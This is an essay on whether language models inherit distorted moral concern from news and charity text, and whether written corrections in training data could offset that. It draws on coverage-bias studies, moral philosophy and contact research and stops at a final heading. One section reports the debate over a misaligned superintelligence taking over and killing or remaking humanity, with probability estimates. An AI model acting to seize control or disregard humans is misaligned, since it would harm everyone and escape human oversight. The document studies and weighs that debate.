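# Whether human corrections of mediated moral bias are already recorded in training text

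## The question, and the argument on each side

People learn about most of the world's suffering from news stories, photographs, charity appeals and novels. These emphasize some things and leave out others, so someone who knows people only through them can care about the wrong people, or care too much or too little about the right ones. This distortion is a *mediated moral bias*. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, get most of their information about people from text. The open question is whether they inherit these biases, and whether the same text also contains human corrections of them.

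A woman in Leeds follows a famine in her newspaper. For months the stories come only from the district with an airstrip, and they show children, aid lorries and foreign doctors. She gives money. Without deciding to, she comes to think of the people there as helpless, and she hardly thinks about the next district, where no reporter went. Then a colleague whose mother lives in the region tells her that his mother and the neighbours have run a kitchen since the spring, and that the hunger is worse further south. She objects that the paper reported otherwise, he gets annoyed, and they argue on and off for a week. By the end she gives to a different fund and pictures different people when she thinks of the famine. This is an example of *lived correction*, a change in one's concern for people that comes from dealing with them, or with others, in person.

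A language model trained on that newspaper's archive also learns from the airstrip stories, but no colleague corrects it over lunch. Suppose, though, that the man's sister wrote an essay about the kitchen, an academic criticized the photographs of the children, and a year later a journalist reached the south and published what she found. Each of these is a *written correction*, a text that identifies or counteracts a mediated moral bias. The sister's essay is *testimony*, a first-hand account by someone who suffered or witnessed what it describes. The academic's work is *critique*, which explains how other texts misrepresent people and why that is wrong. The journalist's piece is *reporting*, a factual account, usually by a third party, that adds what earlier coverage omitted or corrects what it got wrong. The model's archive could contain all three along with the stories they correct. The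 two sides disagree about whether including them would correct the model's bias as the colleague corrected the woman's.

### How developers make a model from text

The first stage is *pretraining*. The developer gives a neural network the opening of a document, has it assign a probability to each possible next piece of text, and adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. The developer repeats this across a very large collection of books, news articles, code and forum threads, called the *training text*. Most of it was written by people for other people. A model that has had only pretraining is a *base model*. If a base model is given the first line of a famine story, it continues the story roughly as a newspaper would, and if it is given the first line of an angry letter about that story, it continues the letter. Pretraining treats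 both as text to predict and does not mark the letter as a correction of the story.

A model needs more than word counts to predict text well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which a man must decide whether to recommend a former colleague for a job he wants himself. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to represent what each of them wants and believes. It has to do the same for the people involved when it continues a speech by a known politician or a quarrel on a web forum. Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, call the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way personas.

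*Post-training*, the next stage, shapes how the model behaves. Developers use dialogues between a user and an assistant, often with human or automated ratings of the model's answers, to make helpful and accurate answers more likely and harmful ones less likely. Marks and colleagues propose that this stage mostly refines one persona, the assistant, out of the material that pretraining supplied, though they are unsure how complete that account is. If the account is even roughly right, it matters a great deal whether the assistant's behaviour ends up resembling the airstrip reporter's concern or the sister's.

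Here, a model's "concern" means whose interests its answers and actions observably give weight to, and how much. *Why Embodied Knowledge Matters and Why AI Doesn't Understand*, a column in the trade magazine KMWorld, argues that a model without a body has nothing at stake and follows its rules without caring about them. That may well be true, but the question still applies, because a system that sorts famine appeals for a charity can sort them badly whether or not it feels anything.

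### Residual kindness and the narrow target

The same question comes up, with higher stakes, in the debate over what a very powerful AI would do with people if its developers failed to give it the goals they intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think it would by default kill everyone. In *sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, Steven Byrnes puts them on one side of the wider dispute over how likely AI systems are to turn against their makers, and almost everyone who works on language models on the other. He adds that some people in the second camp are very worried too.

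In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers why an AI wholly indifferent to humans might kill them. The AI would have uses for the energy in the sun and in living things, and people who had built one superintelligence might build a second that could threaten it. Many readers accept this but doubt that the AI would be indifferent. They reason that it will have picked up a little human kindness from human writing, which may be enough for it to spare people.

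Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), argued in comments under Soares's posts that small amounts of kindness matter. He guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI something like a billionth to a trillionth more resources, so little that even tiny preferences one way or the other would decide the outcome. He argued that humanity would spend far more than a trillionth of its resources, which he put at $100 a year, on many goals, including preserving the environment and respecting gods who almost certainly do not exist. He expects preferences to form messily in AI systems too, which leaves many ways for them to end up caring slightly about the civilization that built them.

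Christiano had two further reasons. The first is that humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, show some kindness to creatures too weak to repay it. One case is weak evidence, but he thinks it is better than speculation about what minds in general are like. The second is that developers train AI systems to imitate humans, in a setting that strongly favours at least the appearance of kindness. He objected to the other side's confidence, but still put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths nearer 50% than 99%.

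In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky calculates that an AI that had enclosed the sun would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its income by leaving Earth its sunlight. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, for $77.18 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would refuse. The comparison does show that a sacrifice being small is no reason to make it. It is a weaker objection to Christiano, who never relied on the sacrifice being small and gave separate grounds for expecting an AI to have a small motive to make it.

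The other answer concerns the kind of caring, and it matters more for a model's view of a famine. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant for the sake of argument that an AI picks up from its training text a weak preference for "free people getting what they want". Acting on that preference, the AI might grant every wish without safeguards, until somebody wishes for the end of humanity. It might decide that nearly all living things count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, which are the most numerous animals. It might permanently govern humanity by the values of the 2020s, when AI training began in earnest. Just as people who love nature would still remove the parasites if they could, an AI that liked humans might alter them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that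 caring about people in the right way is a narrow target.

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly doubt that an AI would acquire preferences from whatever its training text mentions, and they do not predict any of these outcomes. Asked whether training on human data makes AIs more likely to care about human concepts, they reply, "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They compare this to monkeys trying to type *Hamlet*, whose odds remain hopeless even though settling for the first act and correcting the typing errors improves them astronomically.

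Christiano thought that this misdescribed ordinary kindness. He argued that people who try to help a creature and find that it hates the help will try something else, and that they don't need a perfect theory of its good because they can consult it. Soares replied that creatures with inconsistent wishes might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would never have chosen. They did not settle the matter, though Soares said the exchange had moved him a little towards expecting a misaligned AI to keep humans around and warp them rather than kill them.

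In Christiano's rejoinder, kindness goes right because the person being helped can object and the helper then changes course. Training text contains, at best, a record of other people's objections to other people's help. A powerful AI could ask living humans what they want, but whether their answers would change what it does depends on how training has already shaped it.

Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of residual kindness, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, are closer to Christiano's view. He guesses an 85% chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because it cared itself or because others who cared would give it an incentive, and a 25% chance that a takeover would end in human extinction. He also thinks it possible, though unlikely, that training would have the opposite effect, because humans are so prominent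 in the data that an AI might acquire preferences about them that amount to killing or remaking them. A commenter on the post put the chance of even a little care at no more than 10 to 15%, and the chance of care that came from training at about 1%. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort, and neither his figures nor the commenter's deserve much weight, since they are far apart and not based on data.

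All of this concerns whether an AI would care about people and whether that care would take a tolerable form. Mediated moral bias adds a further difficulty, because if any kindness carries over from human writing, so does that writing's picture of who there is to be kind to. In the document that sets out the character it wants its model Claude to have, Anthropic writes that Claude emerged "primarily from a vast wealth of human experience". Strictly, Claude emerged from what people wrote about their experience, which can differ from the experience itself, as the woman in Leeds would have learned from her colleague.

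### The premises and the reply

The argument that a text-trained model is worse placed than a person has three premises.

1. Reports distort concern for the people they describe.
2. In humans, lived dealings hold the distortion in check.
3. A text-trained model has the reports without the dealings.

Therefore the model's concern is distorted and unchecked.

If training carries the distortion over into behaviour, the first and third premises would be enough to make the model's concern distorted. The second premise supplies the contrast with people, and it is easy to accept too quickly. The woman in Leeds was lucky to have a colleague from the region, and many readers of the same paper have no such colleague. So the premise holds only if such encounters are common enough to matter, or if dealing with people in general improves one's concern for strangers one will never meet. If neither is true,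 the model may still be biased, but it is no worse off than the average reader.

Premise 3 is also too strong, since current models learn from images and from ratings of their answers as well as from text. The images change little, because a photograph of a hungry child is just another report. Ratings are a more serious exception, because someone who marks an answer down is in a sense dealing with the model, even if the rater has never been near a famine. The premise is safer if it says only that a model has very little of what the colleague gave the woman.

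The conclusion also has a gap, because it follows only if nothing else can substitute for the missing dealings. The reply proposes a substitute and makes four claims.

(a) People with lived experience wrote their corrections down.

(b) Those writings are in training text.

(c) Training turns them into corrected behaviour.

(d) This does the work of lived correction.

The later sections test the premises and then each of these claims in turn. The reply needs all four claims, though each can hold in part, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next. The KMWorld columnist accepts something close to (a), attributing what models can do to "the millions of situated bodies that thought things and wrote them down". The same column includes a caution relevant to both (a) and (b): models are better at simulating the classes of people who "were allowed to speak in ways that could be preserved".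 In the famine, the sister had the time and schooling to write an essay. The women who ran the kitchen with her mother may have had neither, and the worst-hit district may have produced no essays.

Claim (c) could fail even with a complete archive, because models, like people, can have a correction available and not act on it. A model might summarize the academic's critique of famine photographs perfectly for one user, then write the next user a fundraising letter featuring the helpless child and the foreign doctor.

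Claim (d) is stronger still. Suppose that training repairs a model's treatment of every famine that critics have written about, and then a new famine begins. The first stories come from places with an airstrip, and no one has yet written the essay that will correct them. The woman can ask her colleague about them that same afternoon. To do as well, the model would have to have learned from the old corrections how to doubt the new stories and which people to ask about them.

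## How reports distort concern for distant people

The argument's first premise is that reports distort concern for the people they describe. This distortion, called mediated moral bias, can come from selection, when editors decide which suffering to cover; from presentation, for example when a report shows people as helpless or dangerous; or from the reader's response, if a child's name moves her more than a death toll does. The evidence is much stronger for some of these sources than for others.

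Accurate reports can produce a mediated moral bias. Every story the woman in Leeds read about the famine may have been accurate, but the stories still led her to care about one district and forget the next. No newspaper could fix that by printing a correction, because it had nothing to retract.

Unequal concern is not always a bias. Many people believe, after thinking about it, that they owe more to their neighbours or fellow citizens than to strangers. Someone who gives to a Leeds food bank for that reason is not biased in this sense, even if she is mistaken. A rough test is whether she would stand by the reason for the difference once she knew it. She might well stand by giving more to people because they are her neighbours, but hardly because they live near an airstrip.

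### Which suffering gets reported

The aid organization CARE ranks humanitarian crises each year by how little coverage they get. For CARE's 2025 *Crisis Report*, the monitoring company Meltwater searched about 345,000 online outlets from January to September. It found about five million articles on 43 crises, each affecting at least a million people. CARE writes that nearly half of the articles concerned the conflict in Gaza, but its own count for Gaza and the West Bank, 1,908,112, is closer to 38%. The Central African Republic, where 2.4 million people needed aid, had the fewest, with 1,532.

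Dividing the number of articles by the number of people in need gives a fairer comparison. CARE does not say how many people are in need in Gaza and the West Bank, but their total population is about 5.5 million, and dividing by that gives a lower limit on the rate.

| Crisis | Articles | People in need | Articles per thousand in need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia | 2,980 | 5.5 million | 0.5 |
| Central African Republic | 1,532 | 2.4 million | 0.6 |
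| Zimbabwe | 5,905 | 7.6 million | 0.8 |
| Namibia | 2,379 | 1.3 million | 1.8 |
| Burundi | 5,879 | 0.6 million | 9.8 |
| Gaza and the West Bank | 1,908,112 | at most 5.5 million | at least 350 |

By this measure Zambia did slightly worse than the Central African Republic, and Burundi did much better than its place in the bottom ten suggests. The Central African Republic and Gaza differ by a factor of more than 500. The ten least-covered crises together had 40,061 articles, fewer than CARE counted about Labubu, a fashionable toy.

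Some of this difference has an innocent explanation. Journalists also cover the war in Gaza because it is a diplomatic crisis and a domestic political issue in many countries. According to CARE (2026), Meltwater searched only in Arabic, English, French, German and Spanish, so the count for Angola, ranked seventh from the bottom, omits the Portuguese-language press. But the search did include French, an official language of the Central African Republic. CARE also raises money for the crises it ranks. These factors don't come close to explaining a 500-fold difference. Farai Shawn Matiashe, a Zimbabwean journalist whom CARE consulted, attributes much of the difference to money. Newsrooms on tight budgets follow the interests of audiences in rich countries, he says, and many cannot pay for the insurance and security escorts needed to visit a crisis area.

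In *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, Fetzer and Garg (2025) analyzed 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries. They measured how much more often each country's media mentioned another country in the three days after a disaster there. Mentions rose by 7.4% on average after an earthquake and by about 2% after a wildfire. They found no reliable rise after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures.

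Deaths drew coverage everywhere, but how much depended on where people died. Fetzer and Garg's model predicts that a storm that kills 100 people in Bangladesh gets about as much extra attention in German media as one that kills 43 in Italy. In Indian media, 45 deaths in Bangladesh count for as much as 100 in Italy. These predictions are for imaginary storms, and the model explains only about 19% of the variation in coverage, so the exact ratios are not very reliable. A German editor could defend the preference for Italy because many readers have friends or relatives there, and some readers would stand by that reason. The preference could therefore be bias, or it could be the considered partiality that the definition excludes.

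Two storms in India are a clearer example. In May 1999 a storm killed 278 people on the same day that a boy shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre. American television news covered the shooting and ignored the storm. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the networks had covered an Indian storm that killed 250. Two days later the US ambassador declared that storm a disaster, which released American aid, but he made no declaration for the 1999 storm.

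Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, asked whether the same thing happened across 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. Severe disasters attract both more coverage and more aid, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that coverage leads to relief. They needed something that changes coverage but is unrelated to a disaster's severity. They used the Olympic Games and "news pressure", the number of minutes that the evening news gave to its top three items, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. Neither was related to how many people a disaster killed or affected.

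When the top three news items ran 2.4 minutes longer, the chance that the networks covered a disaster fell by 4 percentage points, and the chance that the United States sent relief fell by 3. Those are large drops, given that the networks covered only about a tenth of disasters and about a fifth received relief. To have the same chance of relief, a disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day, and a disaster during the busiest news needed about six times as many deaths as one during the quietest.

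For disasters that make the news only when little else is happening, Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that coverage raised the chance of relief by around 70 percentage points, though with a standard error of 25. The average effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points, because catastrophic earthquakes get aid and small landslides don't, whether or not they are covered.

A big story may distract officials as well as journalists, in which case the missing coverage would not be the cause. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore removed the four summer Games that had caused political trouble, and the result held. They also removed the third of disasters that coincided with the busiest news in each year. The estimates stayed about the same size, though with less data some of them were no longer statistically significant. They could not establish why officials responded to coverage.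 Voters may have pressed for action, or officials may have wanted the publicity. The study is also limited to ambassadors and television before 2002, and it did not measure what viewers felt. Still, it is the best evidence for the premise, because nobody thinks that a flood victim has a weaker claim to help while the Olympics are on.

The same study found that slow disasters get less news coverage. Famines were among the least newsworthy natural disasters, although the economist Amartya Sen had argued that the press steers government relief towards them, because they are dramatic, and away from everyday hunger. Eisensee and Strömberg calculate that 38,920 people must die in a food shortage to match the expected coverage of one death in a volcanic eruption, and that 45 must die in an African disaster to match one in Europe. There is no doubt that food shortages get less coverage than eruptions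 that kill as many people, but the first figure is less precise than it looks. In the study's model, the chance of coverage rises with the logarithm of the number of deaths, so a difference of some tens of percentage points becomes a ratio in the tens of thousands.

News selection also shapes the historical record. In *On the coloniality of news mobilities*, Kouadio points out that Reuters, the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse have stored their output for decades, and that few institutions in the places they cover hold anything comparable. A historian of the Central African Republic will have to start largely from what foreign agencies chose to send.

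### How reports portray people

In December 1994 the essayist Christopher Hitchens challenged readers of *Vanity Fair* to find "anything like a success story" anywhere in Africa, and wrote that human life there was at its "nastiest, most brutish, and shortest". South Africans of all races had voted together for the first time that April. Bunce (2016), in *The International News Coverage of Africa*, cites the passage as an example of reporting that was not unusual at the time, and quotes the novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie, who says that the trouble with stereotypes is that they are incomplete, not that they are false. The famines and epidemics Hitchens listed were real, but he stereotyped Africa by letting them represent some fifty countries.

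A portrayal is passive when it shows people only as sufferers who wait for outsiders, as the airstrip stories did. A reader may feel great pity for them without learning that local people are running a kitchen. Other portrayals remove the pity as well. One example is coverage of the Mau Mau revolt against British rule, which began in Kenya in 1952. *Why Change The Way We Write About Africa* (2023) says Western coverage made the rebels out to be terrorists and criminals with communist links and never properly explained what the movement was.

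Several researchers have asked whether the usual complaints about coverage of Africa are true in general, rather than only of selected examples. In *The myth of representations of Africa*, Scott (2015) reviewed the empirical research on US and UK media published between 1990 and 2014. He concluded that it covered too few countries, events and outlets to show how those media portray Africa. Nothias then tested three common complaints on 282 articles from eight British and French newspapers: that coverage systematically talks of "darkness" and "tribalism", that it treats Africa as one country, and that it relies mainly on Western voices. He found support for none of them, although the papers sometimes conflated different things, and assumptions about African leaders affected how they framed African speakers. In an essay for the magazine Geeska, he also criticises Western coverage of the conflict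 in the Democratic Republic of Congo as inaccurate, oversimplified and racially biased.

Studies disagree about whether coverage of Africa has become less negative. Bunce compared articles with "Africa" in the headline in four newspapers from Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. Her coders judged 52.7% of them negative in 1994 and 31.7% in 2013. In *Afro-Pessimist or Africa Rising?*, Bleich, Chugh and colleagues (2020) used software to score the words in 139,012 articles from four American newspapers as positive or negative, and compared the results with a sample of ordinary newspaper articles. Articles that mentioned Africa were modestly more negative than ordinary ones, and the difference grew when there were many of them. Their tone did not improve between 1994 and 2018.

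Both methods have weaknesses. Bunce compared only two years, and the first was the year of the Rwandan genocide. Bleich and colleagues' software would give a lower score to a respectful interview with massacre survivors because it would contain many grim words. More importantly, tone is a poor measure of stereotyping, since an upbeat article can stereotype people as much as a gloomy one. Neither study measured whether articles showed people acting on their own behalf.

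Efforts to improve how reports portray distant people could also worsen the selection of whom they cover. In Bunce's sample of news agency reports on eight populous African countries, humanitarian stories fell from 17.3% of all subjects in 1994 to 1.9% in 2013. Some of that fall reflects coverage of Rwandan refugees in 1994, but even without those stories the number dropped from 33 to 10, and no report in the 2013 sample focused on famine, drought or disease. Hunger and malaria had not disappeared from those countries, so their better image may owe something to leaving people out. The sample covers only 24 days in each year, too few to settle whether it does.

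### One name or many

Readers may add a distortion of their own. The *identifiable victim effect* is the tendency to give more to one named, described person than to a larger group described by numbers. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reports the best-known test. Some people saw an appeal with a photograph of Rokia, a girl living in poverty in Mali, and others saw an appeal with figures on how many people needed help. The appeal with Rokia's photograph raised considerably more, and adding the figures to her story reduced what people gave. Teaching people about the effect made them give less to the named person and no more to people described by numbers. *Sympathy and callousness* treats the bias as inconsistency in how much people care, so the effect does not show that the generous response to Rokia was the mistaken one.

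*Compassion fade* is the tendency for concern to weaken as the number of victims rises. Researchers often conflate it with the identifiable victim effect, but Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016), in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, treat the two as separate and propose that different mental processes produce them. An appeal could name all eight children in a ward or mention one anonymous child, so the number of victims and whether they are identified can vary separately. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, found that the decline may begin with the second endangered life, and that describing several lives as a single unit reversed it.

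Both effects now look much weaker than their reputation. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) reviews the recent evidence. In 2016 Lee and Feeley pooled 41 results on identified victims and found an average correlation of 0.05. That is a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation (d of about 0.10) between donors who saw an identified victim and donors who did not. If one donor were picked at random from each group, the one from the first group would be more generous about 53% of the time, against 50% if there were no effect. The three largest studies in the pool found almost no effect.

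Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, then repeated the Rokia study with a preregistered design, which means they set their plan of analysis before collecting the data. They found no effect. Identifiability explained an estimated 0% of the variation, and the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval was 0.3%. They also reanalysed Lee and Feeley's pool of studies, allowing for journals' likely preference for publishing positive results, and the correlation shrank from 0.05 to 0.002. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* objects that the statistical method behind such reanalyses pulls estimates towards zero, so a figure near zero does not show that there is no effect. This is a fair reason to discount the 0.002, but it does not apply to the failed replication, which did not depend on pooling old studies.

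Majumder and colleagues replicated a 2005 study by Kogut and Ritov. In the original, which had about 28 people in each group, those who read about one identified sick child offered almost 50% more than those who read about one unidentified child. Majumder and colleagues recruited 2,003 Americans online. Average willingness to contribute was 2.75 for the identified child and 2.85 for the unidentified one, a difference well within chance. Whether there was one child or eight also made no difference.

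*The elusive power of the individual victim* also reports null results. In two studies, changing the number of people in need altered neither feelings nor willingness to donate. The paper also cites research on news readers, whose sharing and commenting depended much more on a story's topic and how close to home it was than on whether it focused on one person. The experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* help to explain why focusing on one victim seems so obviously effective to people who write appeals. Pictures and personal stories raised the emotion that participants reported but not their willingness to donate, and in one experiment a personal letter about a child with cancer lowered that willingness. One of the later experiments did find some compassion fade, but the effect does not appear consistently.

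Majumder and colleagues did find one preference in their experiment. Participants were more willing to help victims from their own group than outsiders, most clearly when there were eight victims. This fits what Fetzer and Garg found in the world's news, and it is ambiguous in the same way, because some participants might defend the preference if asked.

### A gap that no reader notices

The premise that reports distort concern therefore rests mainly on the selection of what gets covered. Coverage is far out of proportion to need, and in at least one well-studied setting, aid followed coverage for reasons unrelated to the victims. Stereotyped portrayals exist, but how common they are is disputed. Naming a single victim, such as Rokia, has a small effect on giving at best, so an argument that text distorts concern should not rely on it.

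A reader who dislikes a photograph of a starving child can ask who took it and what lay outside the frame, but she has nothing to question when a famine goes unreported. The woman in Leeds did not think about the southern district at all, and nothing in her newspaper looked incomplete. As CARE puts it, things that people do not hear or read about often appear not to exist. Critics, too, mostly write about texts they have seen, so written corrections may well be scarcest for the people the original reports left out.

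## How dealing with people in person corrects concern

The argument's second premise is that dealing with people keeps mediated moral bias in check. The woman in Leeds spent a week arguing with her colleague about the famine, which helped her in at least five ways, some of which might not require a colleague.

1. It showed her a particular person in detail, a woman who had run a kitchen with her neighbours since the spring.
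2. It made her feel something, both for that woman and for her son.
3. It exposed a mistake, because he could tell her what the paper had missed.
4. It attached a cost to the mistake. He got annoyed, and she had to go on working with him.
5. It went on long enough to start a habit. After a few more arguments of this kind, she might wonder about the next district without any prompting.

These functions don't always occur together. A charity film could supply the detail and the feeling without correcting the mistake, while a map of hunger across the region would expose the mistake but probably leave her unmoved. People who defend the premise usually mean all of these functions together, but the philosophers they can cite disagree about which one matters.

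### Correcting for distance

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–1740), David Hume explained moral approval by sympathy, the process by which one person's feelings pass to another. Sympathy weakens with distance, so people feel more for acquaintances than for strangers, and more for compatriots than for foreigners. Yet he noted that they approve equally of the same virtue in China and in England, which is puzzling if approval comes from sympathy.

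Hume's solution is that people correct for their own position when they judge. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces, but nobody thinks it has become less beautiful. A master may feel more affection for a diligent servant than for Marcus Brutus, whom he has only read about, but he doesn't rate the servant's character higher, because he knows Brutus would have affected him more in person. Hume writes that people also blame a bad act they read about in history as much as one committed recently in their neighbourhood. To judge someone's character, they take a general point of view, setting aside their own position and sympathizing with the people who deal with that person.

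People correct for their own position when they judge because they have to talk to one another. If everyone judged only from their own position, they would constantly contradict each other and could hardly converse. On this account, people develop a shared standard by talking every day with others whose positions differ from theirs, so a hermit would have little reason to develop one.

The correction may change what people say more than what they feel. Hume says experience teaches a method of "correcting our sentiments, or at least, of correcting our language" where the feelings are too stubborn to change, and he thinks people seldom heartily love what is far away. A man may dislike a badly designed house on its owner's behalf and still refuse a shilling towards rebuilding it. Similarly, a reader in Leeds could sincerely call two famines equally terrible and give only to the one in her newspaper.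 Hume was writing about how people judge character, so applying his account to how much they care about victims takes a further step.

The philosopher James Chamberlain doubts that moral feelings need correcting. Hume is usually read as saying that they vary with distance and that people adjust them by an effort of imagination. In *Hume on Calm Passions, Moral Sentiments, and the "Common Point of View"*, Chamberlain argues that Hume cannot consistently hold this, because Hume's own theory implies that any idea of a benevolent character automatically produces the same calm approval, whether it belongs to someone in China one has read about or someone in England one has met. On his account, affection and other non-moral feelings do vary, and taking the common point of view means leaving them out when speaking of someone in public. Chamberlain finds this view in Hume's later *Enquiry* but leaves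 open what Hume meant in the *Treatise*, where two passages seem to describe correcting moral feelings. If he is right, a reader can judge distant people fairly without meeting anyone, and Hume supports premise 2 less than he appears to.

### The earthquake and the mirror

Hume's friend Adam Smith was more interested in what people do. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he imagines that an earthquake swallows China and the news reaches a humane man in Europe. The man expresses his sorrow, reflects on the uncertainty of life, perhaps speculates about the effect on trade, and then returns to his business as if nothing had happened. He would lie awake all night if he expected to lose his little finger the next day, but he will sleep soundly after the ruin of a hundred million people, provided he has never seen them.

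Smith then asks whether this man would sacrifice the hundred million to save his finger, and answers that the world has never produced such a villain. The man's feelings can't explain his restraint, since he cares more about his finger, and Smith thinks benevolence is too weak to restrain him. Smith credits the *impartial spectator*, an imagined third person with no connection to either party. People learn to view their own conduct as this spectator would. The man still feels very little for the people of China, but he would be ashamed to sacrifice them for his finger.

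Smith thinks that people acquire this spectator in company. Someone who grew up alone could no more think about the merits of his own character than about the beauty of his own face, because he would lack the mirror that other people's expressions and behaviour provide. Schoolfellows don't indulge a small child as its parents do, so the child learns to moderate its anger to win their favour and avoid their contempt. With years of practice this becomes a habit that also works in private, though people often need a real spectator to prompt the inner one. Strangers do this better than friends because they make fewer allowances. In this account, the correction comes mainly from habit and concern about others' disapproval, and knowing a distant person in detail plays almost no part.

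Smith did not expect this schooling to make anyone grieve for China. He thought it sensible to feel little for people we can neither help nor harm, and compared worrying about them to worrying about the world in the moon. That excuse is weaker now than it was in 1759, because the woman in Leeds can send money to famine victims from her desk. They are now within what Smith called the sphere of our activity, so by his own reasoning she has to consider how an impartial spectator would see her choice.

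Both sides of the dispute about language models can cite Hume and Smith. Someone who thinks that a text-trained model lacks an essential check can point to the mirror, the schoolfellows and the conversations that force people to find a common standard, none of which a model has in pretraining. Someone who disagrees can reply that both philosophers say reflection corrects our concern, including our concern for people we know only from books, such as Brutus. People have also written down a great deal of conversation, and Smith says that the novelist Samuel Richardson and the dramatist Racine teach the refinements of love and friendship better than the Stoic philosophers do.

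Hume's reader of history and Smith's humane European both grew up among other people before they read any books, so neither example shows whether reflection could develop from books alone. If Hume is right that people sometimes correct only their language, the written record may also preserve fair verdicts more faithfully than any willingness to act on them, which would weaken the reply.

Nel Noddings, an American philosopher of education, gave encounter a larger role than either of them. In *Caring* (1984) she argued that caring begins when one person attends closely to another and treats that person's needs as reasons to act. It is complete only when the other person receives it as care. She concluded that she had no obligation to care, in this sense, for starving children in Africa, because she could not complete the relation without abandoning people she was already bound to. In *Starting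 at Home* (2002) she gave more weight to "caring about" distant people, which she thought grows out of being cared for and can lead people to support just institutions.

Noddings therefore supports only part of premise 2, the claim that a model without encounters lacks what human care starts from. The premise also requires encounters to improve concern for people one will never meet, and in her earlier book she largely gave up on that idea.

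### What contact does to prejudice

None of these philosophers measured anything, and the nearest thing to a test comes from research on contact between groups. That research took its modern form in 1954, when the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact reduces prejudice when the groups have equal status in the situation, share goals, cooperate, and have the support of authorities, law or custom. Early results were encouraging. A 1946 study, done after the US Merchant Marine began to desegregate, found that the more voyages white seamen had made with Black crewmates, the more positive their racial attitudes were. This looks like habit formation, though the more tolerant seamen may also have been more willing to sign on again.

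Pettigrew and Tropp, in *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (2006), pooled 515 studies with about 250,000 participants from 38 countries. They concluded that contact typically reduces prejudice, even where Allport's conditions are absent. They also found that the improvement extended from the people met to their whole group, and even to groups not involved in the contact. If that is right, premise 2 is well supported. Someone who gets to know a Somali family next door would think better of Somalis in Somalia, and perhaps of foreigners in general.

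A correlation between contact and tolerance is hard to interpret because tolerant people seek out contact and prejudiced people avoid it. To address this, Pettigrew and Tropp compared studies by how much choice participants had about the contact. They judged that contact influenced prejudice more than prejudice influenced contact, but 71% of their studies were surveys and only 5% were experiments.

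In *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated*, Paluck, Green and Green (2019) reviewed only studies that randomly assigned people to contact and measured the results at least a day later. They found 27. Contact typically reduced prejudice in these studies, but the effects were weaker for racial and ethnic prejudice than for prejudice against other groups, such as disabled people. No study examined interracial contact among people over 25. Paluck and colleagues concluded that the evidence had not yet settled whether contact works as a policy.

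The economist Matt Lowe has since estimated a much smaller effect. In *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (2025), he collected 41 preregistered experiments and counted only the outcomes that researchers had named as primary in advance. This prevents researchers from leaving out failures or promoting whichever outcome came out best. Across the experiments that isolated contact from other changes, the average effect was 0.08 standard deviations. Lowe puts Pettigrew and Tropp's average at 0.43 and Paluck and colleagues' at 0.39, but reports that the three studies in Paluck and colleagues' set with a published analysis plan averaged only 0.016. If half of an untreated group would give the tolerant answer to a yes-or-no question, an effect of 0.43 would raise that share to a little over 70%, and an effect of 0.08 would raise it to 54%.

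Lowe's figure deserves the most weight of the three. It comes from nearly 40,000 participants, about half the experiments took place in the Global South, and the results show none of the usual signs of selective reporting. But it averages very different experiences, from a few minutes on a doorstep to months in a barracks. The median contact lasted an hour, whereas the colleague in Leeds had a week.

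Longer contact did not work better, however. In two of the experiments, recruits to the Norwegian army shared rooms for eight weeks of boot camp, which gave them more than a thousand hours together under nearly all the conditions Allport had set. Sharing a room with members of ethnic minorities improved recruits' opinion of immigrants' work ethic, but not their view of whether immigrants make Norway a better place to live. Men who had lived with women showed no lasting change in their attitudes six months later. These results give little support to the idea that repetition alone forms a habit.

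Contact may improve attitudes more when it takes effort. Lowe describes an experiment in a factory in West Bengal that put Hindu workers in all-Hindu or mixed Hindu-Muslim teams. On tasks that needed constant coordination, mixing lowered productivity but also tended to improve the Hindus' attitudes. On tasks where workers could largely ignore each other, mixing neither lowered productivity nor improved attitudes. People who have to make a difficult working relationship succeed may learn something they wouldn't learn in polite company, though one factory is thin evidence for a general rule.

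The most surprising result is that online contact had larger effects than face-to-face contact, by about 0.25 standard deviations. Seven of Lowe's experiments took place online, six of them entirely by text message. This may be because writing to a stranger causes less anxiety than sitting opposite one. But online participants may also find it easier to guess what the researchers hope to hear, and six of the seven studies dealt with supporters of rival political parties, who may be easier to reconcile than other groups. The studies suggest that bodily presence is not the important part of lived correction, but they can't show that reading alone would work, because a live person was writing back.

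### From people met to people read about

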